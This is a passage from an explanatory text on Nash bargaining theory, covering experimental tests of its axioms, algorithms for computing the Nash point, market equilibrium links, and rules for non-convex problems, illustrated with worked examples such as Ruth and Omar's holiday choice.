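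Few pairs accepted an equal contract when another was at least as good for both players and better for one. Equal contracts also lost support when the alternatives became more tempting. 71 per cent of pairs chose 50 each when the alternatives were contracts of 70 and 40, but only 36 per cent did when they were contracts of 240 and 40. A simple preference for equality cannot explain this drop, because the alternatives were more unequal in the second case.

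Pairs with two unequal contracts could choose between them at random, and many did so with rock-paper-scissors. That gave each player 80 points on average, yet when the equal contract offered 70, most pairs took it. Risk aversion is one possible reason, but it would have to be fairly strong, because even someone who values points by their square root, as Omar values cash, would slightly prefer the random choice. Players may also have worried that the loser would back out, since the rules didn't make the result binding, although almost everyone kept their word.

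People also care more about efficiency than exact equality when one side can gain more without the other losing anything. In one of Roth and Malouf's lottery games, one player could have up to 60 tickets and the other up to 30, with no trade-off between them. Under the equal-gains rule, each player gets 30 tickets, and half of the first player's possible tickets go unused. Only one of the 19 pairs chose that split, while 17 agreed on 60 and 30. Roth and Malouf therefore prefer a version of the rule that makes the smaller gain as large as possible and then gives the other party as much as it can have without reducing that gain.

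### Do unavailable options matter?

Early tests supported independence of irrelevant alternatives. In Nydegger and Owen's experiment, the last ten pairs divided a dollar with one player's share capped at 60 cents. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule predicts 37.5 cents for that player and 62.5 for the other, but all ten pairs split the dollar equally. Similar caps made no significant difference in Roth and Malouf's chip games.

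Galeotti and colleagues consider Nydegger and Owen's version a weak test, because 50 cents each was both an equal split and the largest possible total. Few pairs would give that up because of a cap that does not affect it. In the games run by Galeotti's team, removing an unequal contract often reduced support for the equal one. When the equal contract gave each player 50 points, the share of pairs who chose it fell from 46 to 32 per cent. Players may have seen the equal contract as a compromise while each of them had an unequal contract they preferred, but as a sacrifice by one player once the other's preferred contract was removed.

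This evidence does not depend on guesses about utility, because any pair that obeyed the axiom and chose the equal contract from three would also choose it from two, whatever they felt about risk or fairness. But the effect is modest and only just statistically significant. Across all the games, support for the equal contract was 40 per cent with two alternatives and 35 per cent with one, and in the game with 70 points each the difference went the other way.

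### Accepting less than the disagreement payoff

People sometimes accept a negative gain, violating what seems the safest requirement of all. Navarro and Veszteg (2020), in *On the empirical validity of axioms in unstructured bargaining*, had 210 participants in Paris and Tokyo divide 150 virtual hens, whose eggs they could sell for real money. Partners had five minutes to chat and make proposals. The twelve versions of the game varied the number of eggs per hen, the tax on large earnings and what each side would keep if they failed to agree.

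In one version, one player received 180 units of money and the other 30 if they failed to agree. Nash's rule predicts payoffs of 210 and 45, while an equal division gives 100 each. More than half of the agreements in this version left a player with less than they would have received by refusing. The small stakes help to explain this generosity, since a unit was worth one euro cent or one yen. But nobody agreed to an equal division when it would have cost the stronger player 62 per cent of their disagreement payoff.

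Across all versions, 99 per cent of agreements used all the hens, so agreements were almost always efficient. As in the earlier experiments, players did not follow independence of units, since those with more productive hens accepted fewer of them. Taxes that affected only outcomes the players would not have chosen generally made no difference, which supports independence of irrelevant alternatives. When a tax removed better outcomes, the taxed player usually got less, which is consistent with monotonicity.

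Equal division of the final earnings was the most common result, at 46 per cent of agreements, compared with 28 per cent for Nash's rule and 13 per cent for Kalai–Smorodinsky. Some agreements count towards more than one rule because different rules sometimes pick the same division. The rule closest to the data on average was "deal-me-out", which divides earnings equally unless that leaves someone below their disagreement payoff, in which case that person gets exactly their disagreement payoff and the other gets the rest. The alternating-offers game treats outside offers in the same way.

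### From the laboratory to the arbitrator

These results do not show that equal gains is the right rule for an arbitrator. An arbitrator has no duty to copy people who accept less than they would get by walking away, or who give up 26 points so that someone else can gain 6. Both parties might welcome advice that stops them from wasting what they could share. Anonymous students playing for a few pounds or cents may also behave differently from a couple dividing a house.

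The experiments are more relevant if the parties can reject the arbitrator's proposal. In 64 per cent of Navarro and Veszteg's failed negotiations, the player with the weaker disagreement payoff refused to earn less than the other, even when the first offer would have made that player better off than no agreement. If both parties can see the sums at stake, an arbitrator who proposes the Nash point should expect similar resistance, and may have to choose between a rule that looks fair to them and one that produces a larger total.

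Ruth and Omar cannot choose a holiday by equalizing money payoffs, because nobody has put a price on the coast or the mountains. The preference for equal payoffs in the laboratory doesn't show how to compare their utilities, because the experimenters made payoffs comparable by paying both players in the same currency.

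## Finding the Nash point when the feasible set is convex

Applying Nash's rule means finding the agreement with the largest product of gains. Ruth and Omar could compare three holidays by hand, but two companies dividing a thousand items have 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible divisions, too many to check one by one. If the feasible set is convex, they can usually find the Nash point by checking at most a tiny fraction of these.

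### Turning the product into a sum

Let g₁ and g₂ again be the two gains. The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, and a larger number always has a larger logarithm. The agreement that maximises g₁g₂ therefore also maximises

log g₁ + log g₂.

The sum of the logarithms of the gains is concave, meaning that its value at a mixture of two agreements is at least the corresponding weighted average of its values at the two. The product of the gains is not concave, as the gains (1, 1) and (3, 3) show. Their products are 1 and 9, which average 5, but their midpoint, (2, 2), has a product of 4. Their sums of natural logarithms are 0 and 2.20, which average 1.10, less than the 1.39 at the midpoint.

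Because the sum of logarithms is concave and the feasible set is convex, every local maximum is also the global maximum, and a computer can look for it by making small improvements. To see why, suppose that agreement A has a higher sum than any agreement close to it, but a distant agreement B has a higher sum still. Since the feasible set is convex, the parties can move a small way from A in a straight line towards B. By concavity this move raises the sum, which contradicts the assumption that A is better than every agreement close to it.

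Maximising a concave function over a convex set is called a convex program. Wei (2020) explains in *Tutorials on Advanced Optimization Methods* that, under mild conditions, the work needed to solve a convex program to a given accuracy grows only moderately with its size, even in the worst case. For non-convex programs in general, the best known methods quickly become too slow as the programs grow.

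The ellipsoid algorithm is a standard method with this guarantee. It encloses the best agreement in an ellipse, cuts away a part that cannot contain it, and draws a smaller ellipse around the rest. It needs a quick way to check whether a pair of utilities is feasible and, if it isn't, to find a line that separates the pair from the feasible set. Vazirani (2009), in *2-Player Nash and Nonsymmetric Bargaining Games*, notes that the algorithm can then approximate the Nash point as closely as we like.

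The ellipsoid algorithm is very slow in practice, so most people would use another solver. With two parties, they can avoid logarithms by maximising s subject to s² ≤ g₁g₂. Wei shows how to rewrite a condition of this form as a second-order cone constraint, which standard solvers can handle.

Logarithms also cause trouble near the disagreement point, because a gain of zero or less has no logarithm. Vazirani (2010), in *Rational Convex Programs, Their Feasibility, and the Arrow-Debreu Nash Bargaining Game*, describes a case from mobile phone networks, where base stations divided connection time by maximising the sum of the logarithms of users' data rates. When users could set a minimum rate, engineers replaced each rate in the formula with its excess over the minimum, which is Nash's rule with the minimum rates as the disagreement point. The software became unstable because it had to divide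 by this excess, which could be tiny or negative partway through the calculation.

It is safer to begin by maximizing the smaller of the two gains. If the maximum is positive, both parties can gain, and the solver can start from the point that achieves it. In Bill and Jack's barter, this is the equal-gains point, where each gains 6.75. If the maximum is zero or less, no agreement benefits both.

### Following the edges of the frontier

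Lotteries over a finite list of outcomes give the feasible set straight edges, and so do linear constraints on what the parties can do. Chakrabarty, Goel and colleagues, in *Submodularity Helps in Nash and Nonsymmetric Bargaining Games*, give the example of a network with two links, each of which can carry one unit of traffic. The first party can send its traffic over either link, but the second party's traffic must cross both. Every unit the second party sends therefore displaces two units of the first party's, so the frontier is the line u₁ + 2u₂ = 2.

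Any sloping edge of a frontier has the form

g₁ + a·g₂ = b,

where a is the amount the first party gives up for each unit the second gains. Along this line the product is g₁(b − g₁)/a, which is largest halfway between g₁ = 0 and g₁ = b. The best point on the line is therefore

g₁ = b/2 and g₂ = b/(2a).

In the network, if both parties get nothing without an agreement, the first party sends one unit and the second sends half a unit.

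If the best point on the line lies on the edge itself, it is the Nash point, because the feasible set is on or below the line. Otherwise we move from edge to edge, as in the search for the best threats, until we find either an edge that contains the best point on its line or two neighbouring edges where the best point on each line lies beyond the corner they share. In the second case, that corner is the Nash point.

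The barter frontier has four edges in the region where Bill and Jack both gain:

| Edge, as (Bill's gain, Jack's gain) | a | b | Best point on the line | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (18, 0) to (14, 4) | 1 | 18 | (9, 9) | Towards (14, 4) |
| (14, 4) to (12, 5) | 2 | 22 | (11, 5.5) | Towards (12, 5) |
| (12, 5) to (6, 7) | 3 | 27 | (13.5, 4.5) | Towards (12, 5) |
| (6, 7) to (0, 8.5) | 4 | 34 | (17, 4.25) | Towards (6, 7) |

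The Nash product rises toward (12, 5) along both the second and third edges, so the search ends there. We would reach the same corner starting from either end of the frontier.

In the variant where Bill owns the pen and the toy from the start, the Nash point lies inside the edge from (6, 0) to (0, 6). This edge has a = 1 and b = 6, so the point is (3, 3).

Bargaining weights change only where the best point lies on the line. If the first party's weight is α and the second's is 1 − α, that point is g₁ = αb and g₂ = (1 − α)b/a. This is why Ruth and Omar chose the lake for such a wide range of weights. The lake gives Ruth a gain of 7, and the two edges that meet there have b = 22 and b = 11.5, so the lake is the Nash point whenever α lies between 7/22 (about 0.32) and 7/11.5 (about 0.61).

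### Exact answers for two parties

The calculation above uses only addition, subtraction, multiplication and division, so if the data are rational numbers (ratios of whole numbers), both coordinates of the Nash point are too. Vazirani proved that this holds for every two-party problem with linear constraints, and that we can find the Nash point exactly in polynomial time by solving only linear programs. The proof extends a method that Chakrabarty, Devanur and Vazirani used to show the same for a class of markets in *Rationality and Strongly Polynomial Solvability of Eisenberg-Gale Markets with Two Agents*.

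With three parties, the answer can be irrational. Suppose Ruth, Omar and Lena have to choose between two trips or a lottery between them. The first trip gives them gains of 1, 0 and 2, and the second gives them 0, 1 and 1. If they take the first trip with probability p, the product of their expected gains is

p(1 − p)(1 + p) = p − p³,

which is largest when 3p² = 1. The probability is then 1/√3, or about 0.577, which no fraction equals exactly. With two parties, the product along an edge is quadratic, and setting its derivative to zero gives a linear equation. A third party makes the product cubic, and the equation becomes quadratic. For most purposes this hardly matters, since a convex solver can still find as many decimals as anyone wants.

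A frontier can have too many edges to follow one at a time, so Vazirani searches over the exchange rate a, halving the range of candidates at each step. For a given rate, one linear program finds the largest value of g₁ + a·g₂. Two more find the smallest and largest g₁ at which the parties can reach that value. If these differ, they mark the ends of an edge, and the formula for the best point applies. If they are equal, the result is a corner, and further linear programs find the range of rates at which this corner is optimal.

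A corner is the Nash point if the ratio of the gains there, g₁/g₂, lies within the range of rates for which that corner is optimal. At (12, 5) the ratio is 2.4 and the range is 2 to 3, so this corner is the Nash point. At (6, 7) the ratio is about 0.86, below the range of 3 to 4, so the search would continue with a lower rate. The number of steps grows with the number of digits needed to write down the rates, not with the number of edges.

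### Curved frontiers

Without linear constraints, even two parties can have an irrational Nash point. Suppose Ruth and Omar are again dividing 100 units of cash, but now both value an amount by its square root. The squares of their utilities add up to 100, so the frontier is a quarter circle of radius 10. If they fail to agree, Ruth gets 25 units, worth 5 to her, and Omar gets 4, worth 2 to him.

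Write x for Ruth's utility from the agreement and y for Omar's. At the Nash point, the slope of the circle has to match the ratio of the gains, which gives

y(y − 2) = x(x − 5).

If we substitute 100 − y² for x², isolate the remaining x and square both sides, we get

(2y² − 2y − 100)² = 25(100 − y²).

This equation has degree 4. Squaring can introduce false solutions, so we need a root that also satisfies the original equation and gives both parties a gain. That root is y = 6, with x = 8. Ruth gets 64 units of cash and Omar gets 36.

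That neat answer is a coincidence. If Omar got 1 unit instead of 4 when bargaining failed, his utility at the Nash point would be irrational, about 5.68, and he would get about 32.3 units.

Vazirani also found a geometric solution for this circular case. A point on the circle is the Nash point if the line to it from the disagreement point makes the same angle with the horizontal as the line to it from the centre makes with the vertical. For Ruth and Omar, the first line rises 4 for every 3 it moves across, and the second moves 8 across for every 6 it rises, so both angles are about 53 degrees.

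### Why it is enough to maximise weighted sums

Often the feasible set is given as a long list of possible outcomes, or as a set of rules that generates them, rather than by its edges or an equation. If the parties can use lotteries, we can still find the Nash point efficiently, as long as we can efficiently find the outcome with the largest weighted sum of the two parties' utilities for any choice of weights.

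This condition is often easy to meet. When values are additive, meaning that a bundle is worth the sum of its goods' values, giving each good to the party with the higher weighted value for it maximizes the weighted sum. This takes one comparison per good.

Munoz de Cote and Littman (2012), in *A Polynomial-time Nash Equilibrium Algorithm for Repeated Stochastic Games*, used such a search for two players who repeatedly play a game in which they move around a grid towards their goals. There are far too many joint plans to list, but finding the one with the largest weighted sum of payoffs is a standard planning problem. The search keeps two outcomes, one favouring each player. It finds the exchange rate at which their weighted sums are equal, then looks for the outcome with the largest weighted sum at that rate. If that sum is larger than theirs, the new outcome replaces one of them. Otherwise,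 the two outcomes lie on the same edge of the frontier.

Munoz de Cote and Littman were looking for the equal-gains point, but only the test for which outcome to replace depends on this. For Nash's rule, we compare the two gains at the current rate. If the new outcome gives Bill more than Jack at that rate, the Nash point cannot be any better for Bill, so the new outcome replaces the one that favours him. If it gives Jack more, it replaces the one that favours Jack. This is how the search goes when we start from the two extremes, in which one person gets all nine goods:

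| Outcome that favours Jack | Outcome that favours Bill | Rate at which they tie | Best outcome at that rate | Who gains more at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (−12, 10) | (22, −6) | 2.125 | (12, 5) | Bill, 12 to 10.6 |
| (−12, 10) | (12, 5) | 4.8 | (−2, 9) | Jack, 43.2 to −2 |
| (−2, 9) | (12, 5) | 3.5 | (6, 7) | Jack, 24.5 to 6 |
| (6, 7) | (12, 5) | 3 | No improvement | – |

The last two outcomes are the ends of an edge. On the line through them, the Nash product is largest at (13.5, 4.5), which lies beyond the end at (12, 5), so (12, 5) is the Nash point. The search maximised four weighted sums without listing the 512 distributions.

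Each step at least halves the area in which better outcomes might still lie. For the equal-gains point, Munoz de Cote and Littman's bound implies that if utilities range from 0 to 100, 28 steps are enough to bring the smaller of the two parties' gains within 0.01 of its maximum.

The search also shows why the parties never need a lottery over more than two outcomes. The Nash point is either a corner of the frontier, which is a single outcome, or a point on the edge between two corners, which is a lottery over those two. Points below the frontier may need a lottery over three corners, because a point in a set with N dimensions may need N + 1, as *The Mysteries of Security Games* (2016) explains.

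With more parties, we have several exchange rates to adjust, but the same condition is enough to approximate the Nash point. The ellipsoid algorithm needs a way to separate infeasible points from the feasible set. Martin Grötschel, László Lovász and Alexander Schrijver proved that for a set with linear constraints, we can do this in polynomial time exactly when we can maximise every weighted sum over the set in polynomial time. *The Complexity of Computing a Robust Flow* (2017) states the theorem formally.

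A more practical method also uses weighted sums. It starts from any agreement that benefits everyone, weights each party's utility by 1 divided by its current gain, finds the outcome with the largest weighted sum, and moves part of the way towards it. It then recalculates the weights and repeats. *Time-Efficient Algorithms for Nash-Bargaining-Based Matching Market Models* (Panageas, Tröbst and Vazirani, 2021) applies this method to markets that match people with goods, firms or roommates, where matching and flow algorithms that are fast in practice can find the outcome with the largest weighted sum.

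Suppose Bill and Jack start at (14, 4), where the product is 56. The weights are then 1/14 and 1/4, and the outcome with the highest weighted sum is (6, 7). Moving about a fifth of the way there raises the product to 57. The weighted sum is 2 at the starting point and about 2.18 at (6, 7), so no agreement can have a product above 56 × (2.18/2)², or about 66.5, and the true maximum is 60.

The solver has to maximize the weighted sum of utilities for every set of weights, not just equal ones. *Reducing Leximin Fairness to Utilitarian Optimization* (Hartman, Aumann and colleagues, 2024) states the same requirement for the leximin rule, which makes the smallest utility as large as possible, then the second smallest, and so on. The paper proves that when lotteries are available, a solver for weighted sums is enough to find the best agreement under that rule too. Its method also tolerates an approximate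 solver. The search in the table above is more sensitive to solver errors, because a slightly wrong maximum could lead it to discard the wrong outcome.

### Splitting at most one good

When values are additive, the parties need to split or raffle at most one good, however many they have. Vazirani uses this to find the Nash point without any linear programs. First, sort the goods by the ratio of one party's value to the other's. For Bill and Jack, the order is:

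- pen (10)
- box and toy (4)
- knife (3)
- ball (2)
- whip, bat and hat (1)
- book (1/2)

Each exchange rate divides this list into Bill's goods above and Jack's below, leaving undecided only the goods whose ratio equals that rate. If there are several of these, we can give them to Jack one at a time until he has enough, and only the last may need splitting. So to find the Nash point, we only have to find where to divide the list. In the barter deal, the division falls between the knife and the ball, so nothing needs splitting. When Bill owns the pen and the toy from the start, it falls among the whip, the bat and the hat, which is why that deal included a coin toss for the whip.

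The same list shows whether any trade can benefit both. Bill takes goods from the top until he has as much value as he started with, and Jack does the same from the bottom. If any goods are left in the middle, the two can share them and both gain. In the original barter, Bill reaches his starting value of 12 with the pen and half of the box, and Jack reaches his starting value of 6 with the book and one of the three goods above it. The remaining goods are what they can gain from trading.

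This result is useful to an arbitrator because a couple who divide a household by Nash's rule can settle almost everything and leave at most one item to chance. They could also sell that item and divide the proceeds if both value money linearly at the relevant rate. With less at stake in the lottery, the loser has less reason to refuse to honour it. The result depends on additive values. If a single ski is worthless to both of them, they may have to raffle the pair together.

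### Prices that lead to the Nash point

In 1959 Edmund Eisenberg and David Gale found that a convex program of this kind also describes a market. In their market, each buyer i has a budget mᵢ to spend on divisible goods, has additive values, and has no use for leftover money. Let vᵢ be the value of buyer i's bundle. The market reaches equilibrium, with every good sold and every buyer content with their purchases, at the division that maximises the sum over all buyers of

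mᵢ log vᵢ.

When the budgets are equal, this is Nash's rule for goods that nobody gets without an agreement, as Panageas and colleagues note. Unequal budgets give the weighted rule, in which a party with twice the bargaining weight is like a buyer with twice the money.

Suppose Bill and Jack divide the nine goods by Nash's rule, which gives Bill a bundle worth 24 to him and Jack one worth 11 to him. If each has 264 tokens to spend on the goods, the equilibrium prices are 110 for the pen, 66 for the knife, 44 each for the box and the toy, 96 for the book, 48 each for the whip, the bat and the hat, and 24 for the ball. Bill spends all his tokens on the first four goods, paying 11 tokens per unit of value to him. He doesn't buy the ball because it would cost him 12 per unit. Jack buys the other five goods at 24 tokens per unit of value to him, and the knife would cost him 33.

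The prices can be calculated directly from the Nash point. A good's price, as a fraction of the budget, is its value to its buyer divided by the total value of that buyer's bundle. For the pen, this is 10/24 of 264 tokens, or 110 tokens.

A mediator can use these prices to explain the result more clearly than by saying that it maximizes the Nash product. Bill and Jack have the same budget, so either could have bought the other's bundle, and neither wants to. Each can also check the proposal himself by looking for a better bundle within his budget at the listed prices.

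The link to ordinary markets is weaker when the parties already own the goods. In an ordinary market, each party would sell what it owns and spend the proceeds. Nash's rule instead corresponds to what Vazirani calls a flexible budget market, in which each party receives a fixed sum plus the minimum it needs to buy back its disagreement utility. If the fixed sum is 60 tokens, prices in the original barter deal are 5 tokens per unit of value for Bill and 12 for Jack. Bill's budget is then 60 + 12 × 5 = 120 tokens and Jack's is 60 + 6 × 12 = 132, exactly what their bundles cost.

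An ordinary market can lead to a different trade from Nash's rule. If Bill owns the pen and the toy from the start, Jack sells the knife for 6 tokens and buys the book for 4 and the whip for 2. Bill gains 2 and Jack gains 4, whereas under Nash's rule each gains 3. In the market, Jack gets the full price of the knife, which is worth three times as much to Bill as to him. Under Nash's rule, owning the knife helps Jack only through the 2 units of value he would keep if the talks failed.

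## Outcomes that cannot be mixed by lottery

So far, lotteries have filled the gaps between outcomes and made the feasible set convex, but the parties cannot always use them. A court may refuse to settle custody of a child by tossing a coin, or nobody may be able to hold the loser to the result. Conley and Wilkie (1989), in *The Bargaining Problem Without Convexity*, also object on principle, because the parties end up with the result of the lottery. In their view, a rule that selects a lottery ignores whether that result is fair.

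We can still measure the parties' utilities by asking them about imaginary lotteries. But the feasible set contains only the utility pairs from the outcomes themselves, plus any worse pairs the parties can reach by throwing away some of their gains.

### Two outcomes with the same product

Peitler (2024), in *Rational Bargaining*, gives an example in which the only possible gains are (0, 0), (1, 0.9) and (0.9, 1). The last two pairs both have a Nash product of 0.9. Swapping the parties leaves the set unchanged, so Nash's symmetry axiom requires equal gains. Only (0, 0) has equal gains, but both parties prefer either of the other pairs, so symmetry conflicts with efficiency.

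Without lotteries, Nash's proof fails at its second step, which uses them to show that no pair can have a sum above 2 once the Nash point is rescaled to (1, 1). If we choose (1, 0.9) as the Nash point, rescaling turns the other pair into (0.9, 1.11), whose sum is 2.01. The triangle in the third step then leaves out part of the feasible set, so we cannot use independence of irrelevant alternatives to carry the solution over from the triangle.

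The proof can fail even when there is no tie. If the only agreements give gains of (1, 1) and (0.2, 2), the first has the larger product, 1 compared with 0.4, but the second still lies outside the triangle.

Ruth and Omar face a tie in the year when the lake is in a poor state, if they are unwilling to toss a coin:

| Holiday | Ruth's gain | Omar's gain | Product | Ruth's gain as a fraction of her best | Omar's gain as a fraction of his best |
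|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coast | 10 | 2 | 20 | 1 | 0.25 |
| Lake | 5 | 4 | 20 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Mountains | 2 | 8 | 16 | 0.2 | 1 |

A tiny improvement at the coast or the lake would break the tie and decide whether Omar gains about 2 or about 4. If the feasible set were convex, a tiny change in the options could not move the Nash point that far.

### Accepting more than one answer

*An extension of the Nash bargaining problem and the Nash social welfare* (Kaneko, 1980) lets the rule pick a set of outcomes. Symmetry then requires only that, when the feasible set is symmetric, the rule also picks the mirror image of any pair of gains it picks. In Peitler's example, it can pick both (1, 0.9) and (0.9, 1). Kaneko's version of symmetry keeps the idea that the parties' names should not matter but drops the idea that they should gain equally. Nash's original axiom combined the two, as Xu and Yoshihara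 (2020) explain in *Nonconvex Bargaining Problems*.

With this change, Nash's axioms lead to the rule that picks every outcome with the largest product. For example, if we multiply Omar's gains by 2.5, the coast becomes (10, 5) and the lake becomes (5, 10). If these were the only holidays, symmetry would require the rule to pick both or neither, and efficiency would not rule out either. So the rule always picks both or neither of two outcomes with equal products.

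An outcome with a smaller product is not chosen, and the argument for this uses no lottery. Suppose the mountains gave Omar 10 instead of 8. Their product would be 20, and a rule choosing between them and the coast would pick both. If his gain returns to 8, that improved option is no longer available, and independence of irrelevant alternatives leaves the coast as the only choice.

An arbitrator still has to choose one of the tied outcomes for Ruth and Omar. Xu and Yoshihara (2011), in *Proportional Nash solutions*, break ties by comparing the fraction of its best gain that each party gets and choosing the outcome where the smaller fraction is largest. This picks the lake, where both get half. In a second version, a party's best gain is its best among the tied outcomes only. Omar's best gain is then 4, at the lake, and the smaller fraction is one half at both the coast and the lake, so the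 tie remains. Neither version can choose between (1, 0.9) and (0.9, 1).

We can also break every tie in favour of the same party. This gives a single answer but violates symmetry, so it is hard to defend as arbitration between equals, though it may describe a negotiation in which one party makes the final choice. More generally, *On Iterated Nash Bargaining Solutions* (Qin, Tan and Wong, 2023) describes rules that maximise one weighted Nash product after another.

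### Using the lottery only as a guide

Conley and Wilkie (1996), in *An Extension of the Nash Bargaining Solution to Nonconvex Problems*, keep both a single answer and symmetry. Their method has three steps:

1. Find the Nash point as if lotteries were allowed.
2. Draw a straight line to it from the disagreement point.
3. Choose the last point on this line that the parties can reach without a lottery.

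For Peitler's three pairs, the Nash point with lotteries is (0.95, 0.95), and the last reachable point on the line is (0.9, 0.9). To reach it, the parties take one of the two good outcomes, and the one who gains more gives up 0.1. For Ruth and Omar, the method selects the lake, but Omar has to give up 0.25 of his gain of 4, with no benefit to Ruth.

The waste can be much larger. Xu and Yoshihara's survey has an example with possible gains of (1, 36), (36, 1) and (2, 18). All three have a product of 36, but Conley and Wilkie's rule leads to (2, 2). Compared with (2, 18), the second party loses 16 units so that the gains are in the same proportion as they would be under a lottery that nobody can hold. An arbitrator would find it hard to justify this loss to the second party, since the first gains nothing from it. The rule is efficient only in the weak sense that no other pair is better for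 both.

### Frontiers that bend inwards

A third approach keeps Nash's rule and limits the problems to which it applies. Qin, Shi and Tan (2009), in *Nash Bargaining Theory with Non-Convexity and Unique Solution*, found exactly how far this limit can be relaxed for two parties. Their condition, log-convexity, requires the frontier to bend outwards everywhere, with no dents or straight sloping segments, after we replace each gain by its logarithm.

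Taking logarithms turns a weighted Nash product into a weighted sum. The best outcome is then where a straight line, with a slope set by the bargaining weights, touches the frontier drawn in logarithms. If that frontier bends outwards everywhere, the line touches it only once. If it has a dent, then for some weights the line touches both sides of the dent, and those two outcomes tie.

Log-convexity is a weaker requirement than convexity. Suppose the parties can reach gains of (1, 4) and (4, 1). If the set of reachable gains is convex, they can also reach the midpoint, (2.5, 2.5). Log-convexity requires only that they can reach something better for both than (2, 2), where each gain is the geometric mean of 1 and 4.

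Qin and colleagues' example is a pair of firms that sell the same product. The first can make it for nothing and the second for 10 a unit. At a price of p, customers buy 20 − p units in total. The firms can agree on a price and on how much each sells, but not on payments, which might attract the attention of competition authorities. Alone in the market, the first firm could earn 100 and the second 25. If the second earns π₂, the most the first can earn is

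π₁ = 100 − π₂ − 3(5π₂)^(2/3).

This frontier bends inwards because the second firm profits only if it makes some of the units at a higher cost and the price stays above 10. When the second firm earns 12.8, about half of its maximum, the first earns only 39.2.

Suppose both firms earn nothing if they fail to agree. If they sell q₁ and q₂ units, the product of their profits is p(p − 10)q₁q₂. At any price, this product is largest when they sell equal amounts. The price that maximizes it is about 13.9, at which each firm sells about 3.05 units and the profits are 42.4 and 11.9. A coin toss for the whole market would give them 50 and 12.5 on average, but one of them would have to shut down.

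Although the frontier bends inwards, it is log-convex, so there is only one Nash point. Nash's proof still fails, because an outcome such as (96.8, 0.2) lies outside his triangle. Qin and colleagues repair it by drawing a different triangle for each rival outcome. To exclude (96.8, 0.2), we take the feasible pair (64, 1.54) and change the units so that it becomes (1, 1). The rival becomes about (1.51, 0.13), which is inside the new triangle. The axioms require a rule to pick (64, 1.54) from the whole triangle, and still require it after we remove everything the firms cannot reach. But a rule that picked (96.8, 0.2) from the full feasible set would also have to pick it from this smaller set, and it cannot pick both. The same argument excludes every outcome except the Nash point.

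Qin and colleagues also proved that this class cannot be enlarged, apart from some mild conditions on the feasible set. Adding even one problem that is not log-convex creates a tie in that problem for some bargaining weights. The axioms without symmetry then allow one rule that breaks ties in favor of the first party and another that breaks them in favor of the second. The result is useful for firms that can adjust prices and quantities smoothly, but not for Ruth and Omar, because a short list of separate holidays always leaves dents in the frontier.

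### Leaving some outcomes unranked

Kaneko's rule drops an outcome if another has even a slightly larger Nash product. In *The Coarse Nash Bargaining Solutions*, Nakada and Nakamura (2025) think this is too strict when an arbitrator has several criteria or is unsure of the parties' bargaining power. Their rules discard an outcome only if another is a clear enough improvement.

Whether a change counts as an improvement depends on the proportional change in each party's gain. A change that benefits everyone must count, a change that benefits nobody must not, and the combined result of two successive improvements must also be an improvement. The arbitrator can choose any standard that meets these conditions.

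One option is to drop an outcome only if another has a larger weighted product at every plausible set of weights. If Ruth's weight is between 0.45 and 0.55, the mountains drop out because the lake beats them at every weight in that range. The coast beats the lake only when Ruth's weight is above 0.5, so both remain. Another option is to drop an outcome only if another is better for both parties or has a product larger by more than a set threshold, say 10 per cent. Outcomes with products of 20 and 21 could then both remain. If a new outcome with a product of 22.5 became available, the outcome with a product of 20 would drop out and the one with 21 would remain. Kaneko's version of independence of irrelevant alternatives forbids this, because it requires outcomes that the rule once picked together to be kept or dropped together.

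Nakada and Nakamura proved that every rule of this kind keeps all the outcomes that some weighted Nash rule would pick. If the rule treats the parties alike, it keeps all those with the largest unweighted product. However, such a rule may not narrow the choice to one outcome. The most extreme such rule keeps every outcome unless another is better for both parties, which leaves all three holidays on the list.

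### Would a rational arbitrator toss a coin?

These repairs all assume that a lottery would be welcome if the parties could use one. Peitler argues that an arbitrator should never need one. The argument has four steps:

1. Someone who decides for a group should deal with risk as rationally as an individual, and so meet von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions.
2. Under those conditions, a coin toss between two outcomes is worth the average of their values.
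3. An average cannot be higher than both of the numbers that go into it, so the arbitrator cannot strictly prefer the toss to both outcomes.
4. If two people want the same indivisible item, Nash's rule picks an even coin toss and rejects giving the item to either of them. It therefore does not fit the preferences of any rational arbitrator.

The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule fails for the same reason, but the scaled-sum rule, which adds up the fractions in the holiday table, does not. The total is 1.25 for the coast, 1.2 for the mountains and 1 for the lake, so the scaled-sum rule picks the coast whether or not lotteries are possible. If lotteries were possible, Nash's rule would pick one with about a 54 per cent chance of the coast and a 46 per cent chance of the mountains.

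Peitler turned the argument into two axioms. An outcome that the rule picks without lotteries must remain acceptable when lotteries become possible, and if two outcomes are acceptable, so is any lottery between them. These axioms lead to the scaled sum when combined with efficiency, independence of units, a weak form of symmetry and a weak form of independence of irrelevant alternatives. In the example with (1, 0.9) and (0.9, 1), the rule must accept both pairs and therefore every lottery between them, all of which have the same total, 1.9.

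The scaled sum also has a difficulty with rationality, because it violates independence of irrelevant alternatives. If the mountains close, Omar's best gain falls to 4, and the coast, which ranked above the lake, now ties with it at 1.5. Peitler allows this by requiring preferences to be rational within each problem but not to stay the same across problems. Someone who finds that too lenient has a reason to prefer Nash's rule, at least when lotteries are unavailable.

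### Is an equal chance worth something?

The usual objection to the first step comes from a 1967 article by the economist Peter Diamond. Segal, in *Randomization and fairness axioms and objections*, presents it with one kidney and two patients. Giving the kidney to either patient produces a total utility of 1, and so does tossing a coin for it, but most of us would think the toss fairer. *Fairness, Risk Preferences and Independence* shows that even very weak fairness requirements of this kind are inconsistent with the independence condition, so an arbitrator who values equal chances has to give up part of expected utility theory.

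Peitler replies that we may like the toss for reasons that the example should exclude. The loser may feel better about losing a public toss, but then the toss has changed the outcome, so we should imagine a secret toss. We may see the toss as a way to break a tie, which is compatible with indifference. Or we may want to stop a biased arbitrator from helping a friend, but the theory assumes an unbiased arbitrator.

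The replies about ties and bias are sound. The reply about secrecy is weaker, because someone who thinks each patient has a claim to a chance will want the toss even if neither patient hears of it. Peitler also cites the American Arbitration Association's report that its arbitrators decide clearly for one side in over 94.5 per cent of cases. But those cases usually depend on which side is right, whereas the two patients have equal claims.

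Nash's rule is harder to defend when the lottery itself might destroy what is being allocated. Suppose the only available lottery destroys the kidney with probability c and otherwise gives each person an even chance of receiving it. Giving the kidney directly to one person leaves the other with nothing, so the Nash product is zero. The lottery's product is ((1 − c)/2)², which is positive whenever c is below 1. Nash's rule therefore chooses the lottery even if it destroys the kidney 99 times out of 100. An equal chance may be worth some risk of losing the kidney, but few people would accept a risk that high. The fairness objection therefore justifies some use of lotteries, but it does not justify Nash's rule.

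### When the parties choose the gamble themselves

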